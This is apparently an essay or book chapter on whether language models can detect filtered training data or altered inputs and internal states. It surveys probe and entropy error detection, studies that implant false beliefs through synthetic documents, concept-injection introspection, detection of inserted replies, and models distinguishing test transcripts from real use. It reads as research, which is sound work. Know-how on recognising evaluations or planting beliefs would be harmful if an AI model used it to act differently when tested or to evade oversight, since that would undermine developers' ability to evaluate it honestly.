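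Researchers usually score such methods by their *AUROC*, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across 30 combinations of question set and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

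Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly excluded consistent errors that a model learns from false training data, such as common misconceptions. They also excluded false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

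A filter could cause errors that the method catches and errors that it misses. If a filter removes everything about a drug, the model has to guess, and its guesses will probably vary. If the filter removes only part of the evidence, the rest may consistently support a wrong answer. Suppose a model learned about the restaurant in the earlier example from its reviews, and someone asks whether most diners thought the meal was excellent. It could well say yes ten times out of ten, because 60% of the reviews call it excellent. The semantic entropy would then be 0, even though only 30% of diners thought the meal was excellent.

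### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such repeated errors are, whatever their cause. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at random, all mean the same thing. They tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more. So self-consistent errors, which can't be caught by checking whether answers agree, make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

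They then tested four kinds of detector. One uses the output probability. Another asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability it gives to "true". The third is semantic entropy. The fourth is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, in this case to separate right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

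| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it measures disagreement among a model's answers, and Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers agreed. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because the model sometimes varies its answer when it is right. The other detectors don't measure agreement directly, so their lower scores are more informative. Even the probes, which use the model's internal states, did worse on these errors.

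For the last row, a second language model read the question and the first model's answer. The researchers trained another probe on the second model's internal states and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This improved detection of self-consistent errors in every comparison, by about 0.01 to 0.10.

Checking one model's answers with another works because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. When models with 70 billion or more parameters checked the answers of one with 7 billion, the best weighting gave the checker 85% or 100% of the weight, so most of the useful information in those tests came from what the second model had learned. Two models trained on text filtered the same way could share the errors that the filtering caused, and the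 9.6% figure doesn't separate errors by cause.

### Stated confidence at the first wrong step

Some systems prompt a model to state its confidence after each step of a calculation, so that software can go back when the number drops. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether the number drops when the model makes a mistake. Four open models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far.

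Theron kept the problems that each model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each flawed solution. In a check against 100 flawed solutions whose errors people had already located, Claude picked the exact step in 85. The main experiment yielded 2,017 solutions with an error:

| Model | Confidence in the first wrong step | Drop of 10 points or more at a wrong step | Same drop at a comparable correct step |
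|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns give the share of steps at which confidence in the whole solution fell by at least 10 points. Llama's confidence fell this much about twice as often at wrong steps as at correct ones, but it did not do so at more than 91% of wrong steps. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance.

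The models also didn't combine their confidence correctly over several steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six are right is about 74%. But the models gave nearly the same figure for the whole solution as for the latest step.

The models made these errors even though each problem contained everything needed to solve it and each model had solved it on other attempts. High stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, even when the input has not been filtered.

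The confidence a model stated affected what it wrote next. When Theron replaced the stated number at a wrong step with 10%, Phi-4 reached the right answer in 24.5% of continuations, compared with 2.0% when the number was 95%. But at correct steps, the same change reduced its success rate from 93.8% to 75.7%. A low number prompts the model to reconsider a step whether or not the step is wrong, so the number has to come from something that can tell correct steps from wrong ones.

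Phi-4, the largest model tested, has 14.7 billion parameters, and none of the four was a reasoning model trained to check its work as it goes, so the results may not apply to the best current models. Theron also didn't test whether the wrong steps had lower output probabilities.

### What an output probability leaves out

Engineers normally use an image classifier's highest output probability as its confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examined what this number does not measure. One of their classifiers describes each image with 768 features, then turns them into probabilities for 1,000 classes. For any given image, small changes to the features noticeably affect the confidence along one direction and leave it almost the same along the 767 directions at right angles to it.

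This sounds worse than it is. The direction differs from one image to the next, and the calculation covers only small changes, so the classifier isn't ignoring 767 of its 768 features. Shin and Kim also measured how much useful information the confidence leaves out:

1. They removed the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most.
2. In what remained, they measured how far each new image was from the training images of the class that the classifier had chosen.
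3. They combined this distance with the output probability, using a weight set on ordinary test images.

In 379 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, combining the features with the output probability separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the output probability alone, as measured by AUROC. But the average gains were small, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the classifier with 768 features and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for a classifier whose own confidence was less reliable. The confidence already reflected much of the information in the features.

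Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method can't catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class. If a filter had removed every wolf from the training images, a wolf with the features of a typical husky would be close to the training huskies and would pass the check.

### Signs of error inside the network

A network may contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, which found that networks represent calibration and stated confidence in directions at right angles to each other. A probe might therefore find information about errors that asking the model wouldn't reveal.

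*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers gave 16 models a list of eight random noun-action pairs, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the right action from the model's internal states. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight.

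The researchers then used the probe to detect errors, treating an answer as suspect if the probe confidently disagreed with it. This detected errors better than the model's own confidence, measured from its output probabilities, with an AUROC 0.079 higher. For six models, the researchers also changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or its amount without retraining the probe. The probe's average advantage across these three shifts was 0.100. When they combined two shifts, the probe did worse than the model's own confidence for one of the six models.

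Simpler measures did nearly as well in the original test. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible actions scored only 0.025 below the probe, a difference that could be due to chance. The probe's own confidence, without the comparison to the model's answer, was no better than the model's confidence.

Other probes have done worse. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on a model's ordinary use of software tools, then tested them under attack. In one kind of attack on Qwen2.5 14B, three simple measures of uncertainty each detected wrong actions better than the probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe did worse than a rule based only on length in all 20 runs. Probes therefore need to be compared with simple alternatives,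 and success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

In the task with nouns and actions, the right answer was always in the prompt, and the probe could sometimes find it in the network. A filter that works as intended removes such information before the network receives it, so a probe could not find it there.

### When the contrary information never arrived

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can get a fact wrong. A model asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born may guess "Portland" without having learned anything about her. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and that city often appear together in its training text. This second answer is also wrong, but the model is recalling something it learned.

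To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the path by which a subject's name influences the answer. They counted an error as recall if blocking the path changed the answer's probabilities more than it did on average for right answers, and as a guess otherwise. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 were recall errors.

Detectors that used internal states, output probabilities or the subject's popularity separated guesses from right answers with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. For recall errors, the range was only 0.48 to 0.69. Recall errors resemble right answers partly because of how the researchers defined them, but the same pattern appeared when they altered other parts of the network. They conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and are much weaker evidence of whether what it recalls is true.

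Training the model to refuse gave similar results. After training on examples of guesses, it refused 82% of new questions on which it would have guessed, but after training on recall errors, it refused only 33% of new questions on which it would have made such an error. Recall errors made up 14% of all answers about well-known subjects and 1% of those about the most obscure. Users are probably more likely to ask about well-known subjects and less likely to doubt the answers.

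This suggests that detecting a filter depends as much on what it leaves as on what it removes. If a filter removes a subject completely, the model has to guess, and a probe may detect the guessing. The traces that Rathi and Radford found in models trained on filtered medical text are consistent with this. If a filter leaves a one-sided account of a subject, the model recalls that account much as it recalls a fact.

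In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this second case. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as fact, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For all but the most absurd claims, a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

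A stricter test gave the probe a better chance. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims, including the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which contradicts much of the model's training data. But they missed three of five plausible claims about events before the model's training data ended, and every claim about events after that date. The model had no training data that contradicted the claims about later events, such as the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025.

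Asking the models to examine their own beliefs hardly helped. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense made it only slightly less likely to repeat the false claim. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. In one case, a model wrote that 350°F was common advice and still answered 450°F.

The experiment tests filtering only indirectly, because it added false documents, while a filter only removes documents. The probes may have missed the later events partly because those events were plausible to begin with. They may also have caught other claims partly through quirks of the generated text, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. Still, the results fit the idea that a probe can find a conflict between two things a model has learned, but not between something it has learned and something it never received.

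In the extreme case, a filter removes every trace of a drug's withdrawal from sale, leaving the same training text as if the drug were still sold. It follows from the general proof that a probe trained on the same labelled examples will then give the same output whether or not the drug was withdrawn.

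## Whether models can report that their input or internal state was altered

Another way to look for tampering is to ask the model whether anything has been changed. To know the correct answer, researchers make a change themselves, either to the model's internal activity or to its input, and see whether the model reports it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models from the AI company Anthropic with a method called *concept injection*, which has four steps:

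1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the activity in one layer of its network just before it answers. Subtract the average activity for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. In those trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activity in the same layer while the model reads the question and answers.
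4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A second language model graded the answers. To succeed, the first model had to answer coherently, report an injection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because an injection makes a model more likely to write about the concept. A model that had already written about amphitheatres for no apparent reason could guess from its own text what had happened, as any other reader could.

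With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported one. Their false-alarm rate could still be above zero, since a model with a 3% rate would have no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones made the answers incoherent. Sometimes a model denied detecting an injection in an answer that the injection had affected. For example, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

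Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect injections as an excuse to write about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

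The explanation in step 2 made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept. A model with filtered data would usually get no warning either.

Opus 4 and 4.1 were released in 2025, so their success rate is a poor guide to current models. Since then, the main dispute has been about what a correct report means.

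### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The percentages in the first two rows cover only coherent answers and are averages over several strengths:

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
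| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words that had little to do with the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects something unusual without identifying it. On this account, when a model names the right concept, it does so because the injection makes that word more likely.

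Two further results support this. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less for injections at most of the later layers. Wrong names for the concept appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones tended to come later.

Some of the reported detections probably resulted from a tendency to say yes. With injections at many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even with settings that passed this check, it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about itself at those settings, so the tendency doesn't explain all of the detections.

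Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B uses largely separate mechanisms to detect an injected concept vector and to name the concept. One set of internal features produces "no" as the default answer. An injected vector activates other features in earlier layers, and these suppress the first set. Naming the concept depends mostly on later layers.

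Gemma's ability to detect injections came from later training, after it had learned to predict text. Before that later training, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that didn't. The later training also seems to have hidden part of the ability. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

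### An altered state or an odd input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the original test can't distinguish knowledge of an injection from a general sensitivity to irregularity. Whenever Lindsey injected a concept, the model's internal state was also unusual, so a model that detected only unusual states would get the same score as one that detected injections. They therefore added a third kind of trial:

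| Trial | Injection? | Unusual state? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Ordinary prompt with an injected concept | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt telling the model it is obsessed with a concept | No | Yes |

When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in trials where the prompt had been manipulated instead. This alone is weak evidence that they confuse the two, because neither answer describes a manipulated prompt well. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version. None of the three could reliably tell a changed internal state from a changed input.

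Another of Lindsey's experiments used a different task from Singh and colleagues', though its result seems at first to contradict theirs. Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. The model could often repeat the sentence exactly when asked, and could often name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about. So the model doesn't simply treat an injection as extra text. But Lindsey told the model what to report in each question, whereas Singh and colleagues asked models to work out where an oddity had come from. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their result may not apply to those.

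In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words of the input did as well, so the model may not have needed access to its own states.

A general sensitivity to irregularity could still help a model notice tampering, whether or not it counts as introspection. But it would also respond to unaltered but unusual prompts, and it would miss any filter whose output looked normal.

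### The reply in *Latent Introspection*

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, argue that the usual tests can underestimate what a model detects. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. Instead of collecting written answers, they measured the probability that the model gave to "yes":

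| Prompt | Without an injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| The question and a description of the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a document about how models could access their earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The signal was stronger inside the network than in the model's answer. The researchers translated each layer's activity into probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The model therefore had information about the injection that its answer could leave out.

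Some of this information was about the concept itself. The researchers gave the model a list of nine concepts and measured how much its choice depended on which one they had injected. Their scale runs from 0 bits, when the choice is unrelated to the injection, to 3.17 bits, when it always identifies the concept. The score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming, which suggests the two abilities are connected, but this pattern didn't clearly appear in two larger models.

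Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that a readable trace of the injected concept shows only that the injection's effects last, not that the model recognises them. They also didn't test whether the model could tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. A prompt that wrongly described the injection as retraining of the model's weights worked about as well as an accurate one, which suggests that the model couldn't have said what had been done to it.

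The effect of a prompt also varied between models. The document that helped Qwen so much lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The models showed no ability to report the changes. In the main set of trials, their reports separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. But a probe that read the internal activity of two of these models identified altered runs with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration.

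Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, fewer than most of the models that had reported injections without special training. Ferrara also used different alterations and prompts, so the findings don't contradict the earlier ones. Like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Ferrara found that a network can contain clear evidence of a change that the model doesn't report.

### Training models to detect injections

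If a model's internal state carries information about an alteration, training might teach the model to report it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new ones. Qwen2.5 32B did best. Its detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept in 71.2% of trials and gave no false alarms. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reached a detection rate of 43.3%.

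The models learned to detect a particular kind of change. Rivera and Africa showed this by computing new vectors for Gemma 2 9B in several ways and comparing each with the kind used in training. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated:

| How the researchers computed the vector | Similarity to the training method | Detection rate |
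|---|---|---|
| Same method as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The models were trained to ignore random vectors, which partly explains the last row but not the 3% in the row above. An injection as strong as those in training can go almost entirely unnoticed because it points in a different direction.

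The training lowered Gemma's score on a mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%, although scaling back the changes to its weights by a tenth recovered about 20 points without reducing detection. Being able to detect injections didn't make the models less susceptible to them. When the researchers used injections to push Gemma towards particular wrong answers, it gave those answers 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% after. Part of the increase arose because strong injections made the untrained models write nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted answer.

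The researchers could train the models this way because they knew which examples contained an injection. Training a model to report filtering would similarly require correctly labeled examples of filtered and unfiltered data.

### Inserted replies and tests

People can alter a model's input much more easily than its internal activity. For example, a developer can insert text into a conversation as if the model had written it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise such insertions. They used questions about minor preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only those that the model answered consistently. They then inserted text that argued for the other answer and asked the model whether it had written that text.

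Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and gave no false alarms. These rates underestimate its ability, since it detected 95% of one type with stronger prompting.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In another test, the researchers gave models records of seriously harmful behaviour, written as if the model had been responsible. Opus 4.5 said that 88% of them were not its own. But the researchers had no genuine records of Opus 4.5 behaving this way, so they couldn't check how often it would have denied producing genuine records too. In a test on coding sessions, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the sessions by other models, but it also denied producing most of its own successful ones.

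A model may also have to judge whether a whole conversation is real. Developers test models on artificial tasks, and the results can mislead them if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

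Several AI models had written the replies in the benchmark's transcripts of real use, and some models' transcripts looked more like tests than others'. This was a confound, because a model could appear better or worse at recognising tests depending on which models had written the transcripts. In a separate experiment with six models, the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores.

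The cleanest solution is to test each model on transcripts from its own family. When there aren't enough of these, Li and colleagues correct the scores in four steps:

1. Group the transcripts of real use by the family of the model that wrote them and by type, either chat or longer tasks.
2. Within each group, express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average.
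3. Convert these numbers back into scores, using the average and spread of the scores for the tested model's own family.
4. Combine 10% of the adjusted score with 90% of the original.

The correction brought the results closer to those from own-family transcripts for all six models on which it was checked. The 10% weight protects the results from unreliable averages in small groups, but it also limits how much of the bias the correction can remove.

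These tests measure what models can do when asked. They don't show how often a model would raise the question itself.

### A false alarm about the date

A model can also mistake a real change in the world for tampering. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, whose account relies on Karpathy's posts, the model's main training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. Gemini 3 called them AI-generated fakes and described details that supposedly proved it.

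Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini 3 looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised, writing "My internal clock was wrong."

This is one person's account of one conversation, but it shows how an unusual input can mislead a model. The articles did conflict with what Gemini 3 had learned. Both fake articles and real news from after its training data ended would have done so, so the conflict alone couldn't show which they were.

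Bayes' rule shows why search could make such a difference. Suppose a model assigns a 0.1% probability to the year being 2025, and a 1% probability to a user showing it convincing fake articles if the year is still 2024. After seeing the articles, it should raise its probability for 2025 to only about 9%. If it assigns fake results from its own search tool a probability a thousand times lower than fakes from a user, the same news found through search should raise its probability for 2025 to about 99%.

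With a better prior, the model would have avoided the problem. People often use a model for a year or more after its training data ends. If the model had therefore started with a 90% probability that the year was 2025, the user's articles alone would have raised it to 99.9%.

### What year models think it is

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied this systematically with two tests. One asks a model for the current year. The other gives it phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checks the tense of the next verb. A model will usually continue this phrase with "was", but as the year in the phrase increases, it switches to "is" or "will". The first year for which it prefers the present or future tense is its implied current year.

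In 13 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the year implied by verb tenses differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The researchers then tried to change both this implied year and the year a small model, OLMo 2 1B, gave when asked. They did this by telling it the current year, using 351 years between 1900 and 2250. A version trained to use such information gave the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%.

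Larger models also showed this split. Qwen3.5 27B always gave the year it had been told, but its verb tenses fit that year in only 53.3% of cases, the best result among the models tested. A correct answer about the date therefore doesn't show that a model has adjusted its other expectations to match.

The training data cutoff is a filter that lets through text from before a certain date and nothing from after it. The tense test can locate it because the cutoff leaves a fairly sharp edge, like the size limit in Eddington's catch of fish, and because researchers already know what kind of edge to look for.

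Asking a model about the date cutoff that filtered its training data can be less reliable than testing its knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates where a model's training data ends from how well it answers questions about events with known dates. By this measure, xAI's Grok 4 had good knowledge of events up to late 2024. But when the researchers asked Grok 4 when its training data ended, its answer was November 2023.

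### Changes to the background

All the changes in these experiments, except the cutoff of the training data, came after the model had learned what was normal. An injected concept, an inserted reply or news from the following year can stand out as unusual. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections through a mechanism that responds when internal activity differs from what is normal for the context. A filter applied throughout training would help determine what is normal, so activity shaped by the filter would not seem unusual.

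In the control trials, nothing is injected, and models nearly always report this correctly. The zero false-alarm rates show that models don't mistake their ordinary state for an altered one. But their training text was itself a selection from everything people have written, so their ordinary state already includes the effects of any filter on that text. When researchers removed biology or Rust from training text, they didn't ask the models whether anything was missing, so those experiments don't show whether a model can detect such a filter either.

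van Adrichem and colleagues came closer to changing the background itself. They took the text used to teach OLMo 2 1B to follow instructions and added 200 to every four-digit number, including the years. After training on this text, the model usually said that the year was 2223. Its verb tenses still implied 2022, because they came mainly from earlier training on unaltered text.

That disagreement could have alerted someone who compared the two dates. If the researchers had also moved the years in the earlier training text, the tenses would probably have shifted too, and the two dates would have agreed.

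## Checking a source against itself and against independent evidence

One way to check a source against itself is to compare the year a model gives with the year its verb tenses imply. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone can use a source of information to show that it is reliable.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows but doesn't know whether it is reliable. In the version told by Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she can't see into the tank or remember when she last filled it, and she goes through these steps:

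1. She reads the gauge, which shows "full".
2. She concludes that the tank is full.
3. She notes that the gauge showed "full" and the tank was full, so the reading was correct.
4. She does the same on each of the next nine days, whatever the gauge shows.
5. She concludes from ten correct readings out of ten that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this *bootstrapping*. Roxanne compares each reading with a belief she copied from that reading, so a gauge stuck at "full" would also score ten out of ten, as would one whose needle moved at random. Since the procedure can't produce a bad result, her perfect score isn't evidence that the gauge is accurate.

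A dipstick would give her a real test. If the gauge has five possible readings and shows one at random each day, the chance that it matches the dipstick ten days in a row is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million.

Engineers make a milder version of Roxanne's mistake when they check a model only on test data that came through the same filter as its training data.

### The problem of easy knowledge

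An argument is what William Alston called *epistemically circular* if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Alston argued that nobody can defend basic sources such as perception, memory and reasoning in any other way. For example, to check whether someone's past perceptions were true, people have to rely on perception again.

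This makes it hard to find a principle that rules out Roxanne's reasoning without ruling out too much else. Stewart Cohen considered the rule that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Without the rule, Roxanne can know that her tank is full simply because the gauge happens to work, and knowing this on ten occasions seems to entitle her to conclude that the gauge is reliable. Cohen objects that this makes knowledge too easy to get.

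A stricter rule would require her to know that the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it. She would then need another source to check the gauge, and another to check that one, until she came back to a source she had already used. If every source had to meet this rule, it seems that nobody could know anything.

Barnett argues that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the reading. Her confidence in a reading should normally equal the source's *expected reliability*, which is the average of its possible accuracies, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose a barometer that shows only "high" or "low" is equally likely to be perfect or to be right half the time. Its expected reliability is

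0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

Someone who is 75% confident in each of 100 barometer readings expects 75 of them to be correct. They expected the same before they took any readings, so they have learned nothing about how reliable the barometer is. It would seem more reliable only if they trusted its readings more than they had reason to.

This leaves open the harder question about perception and memory. But a filtered data set is more like a fuel gauge than like memory, because a learner can often get evidence about the same subject from another source.

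### Asking a source about itself

The philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Barnett calls this kind of check *self-verification* and shows that it differs from bootstrapping, because the answer could be unfavourable.

Suppose an island has only knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. Carol, a visitor, thinks that the islander in front of her is equally likely to be either. She asks whether he is a knight, and he says yes. A knight would certainly say yes and a fool would say it half the time, so the probability that he is a knight is

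(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

His answer has raised the probability that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3. If he had said instead that another islander was a knight, and Carol had also thought that islander equally likely to be a knight or a fool, she should have given his claim a probability of 3/4. His claim about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who answers that question wrongly always claims to be a knight.

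The benefit disappears if he could also be a knave, who always answers wrongly. Suppose all three types are equally likely. A knave would also claim to be a knight, so after a "yes" the probabilities are 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool. The islander's expected reliability is 50%, the same as before he answered.

Asking a model whether its input has been filtered is self-verification too. The answer "no" is evidence against a filter only if a model with filtered input would be less likely to give it than a model with unfiltered input. By the general proof, the answer is no evidence either way when the filtered and unfiltered worlds produce the same distribution of observed inputs.

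### What contradictions can expose

In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Steup (2013) argues that some circular reasoning is sound. If a witness gives a rich body of testimony, a critical listener can use it to assess the witness. But it is foolish to confirm a crystal ball's reliability by consulting it, and dogmatic to trust a witness solely because the witness claims to be reliable.

A listener can check a long account by looking for contradictions between its parts. Suppose a shop's books list sales of $40, $60 and $25 and separately record a total of $125. If a dishonest employee deletes the $25 sale but forgets to change the total, anyone can see that the two don't match, even without knowing what the shop sold. If the employee also changes the total to $100, nobody can detect the deletion by comparing the list with the total.

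A lack of contradictions is therefore evidence that nothing was omitted only to the extent that an omission would have caused one. If the sale also appeared in a stock count and on a bank statement, the employee would have to alter those too. Similarly, a filter that removes a report from training text leaves a clue if other documents still cite the report, but if it removes the citations as well, the remaining text is consistent.

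### Reasoning from silence

People often treat the absence of news as evidence that something didn't happen. In the Illinois Times, the philosopher Sandy Goldberg describes a conversation with a friend about the large fall in extreme world poverty over the previous two decades. The friend confidently denied that it had happened, because he would have heard about it. Goldberg had earlier written a book chapter titled *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

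The same reasoning works well for some events. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can be confident that it is still standing. According to Goldberg, the reasoning assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would succeed in publishing them, and that the reader would come across the reports.

Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the chance that a true story reaches the reader, which is the filter's s(x) for stories of that kind. Suppose a reader thinks that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, that false claims never appear in the news, and that the steps have these probabilities:

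| | Well-covered subject | Poorly covered subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters find out | 95% | 90% |
| They publish it | 95% | 20% |
| The reader sees it | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that a true story arrives | 86% | 9% |
| Probability of the claim after hearing nothing | 12% | 48% |

Silence is strong evidence when a subject is well covered but almost worthless when it is poorly covered. Goldberg's friend treated a poorly covered subject as a well-covered one.

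The reader can't work out these probabilities from the stories that arrive, but they can take ten similar events from an independent record and count how many their usual news source reported. They may have to repeat the check occasionally, because coverage changes. Goldberg notes that many people still expect the local coverage they had before so many outlets closed, so they read too much into a lack of local news.

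### Bubbles and echo chambers

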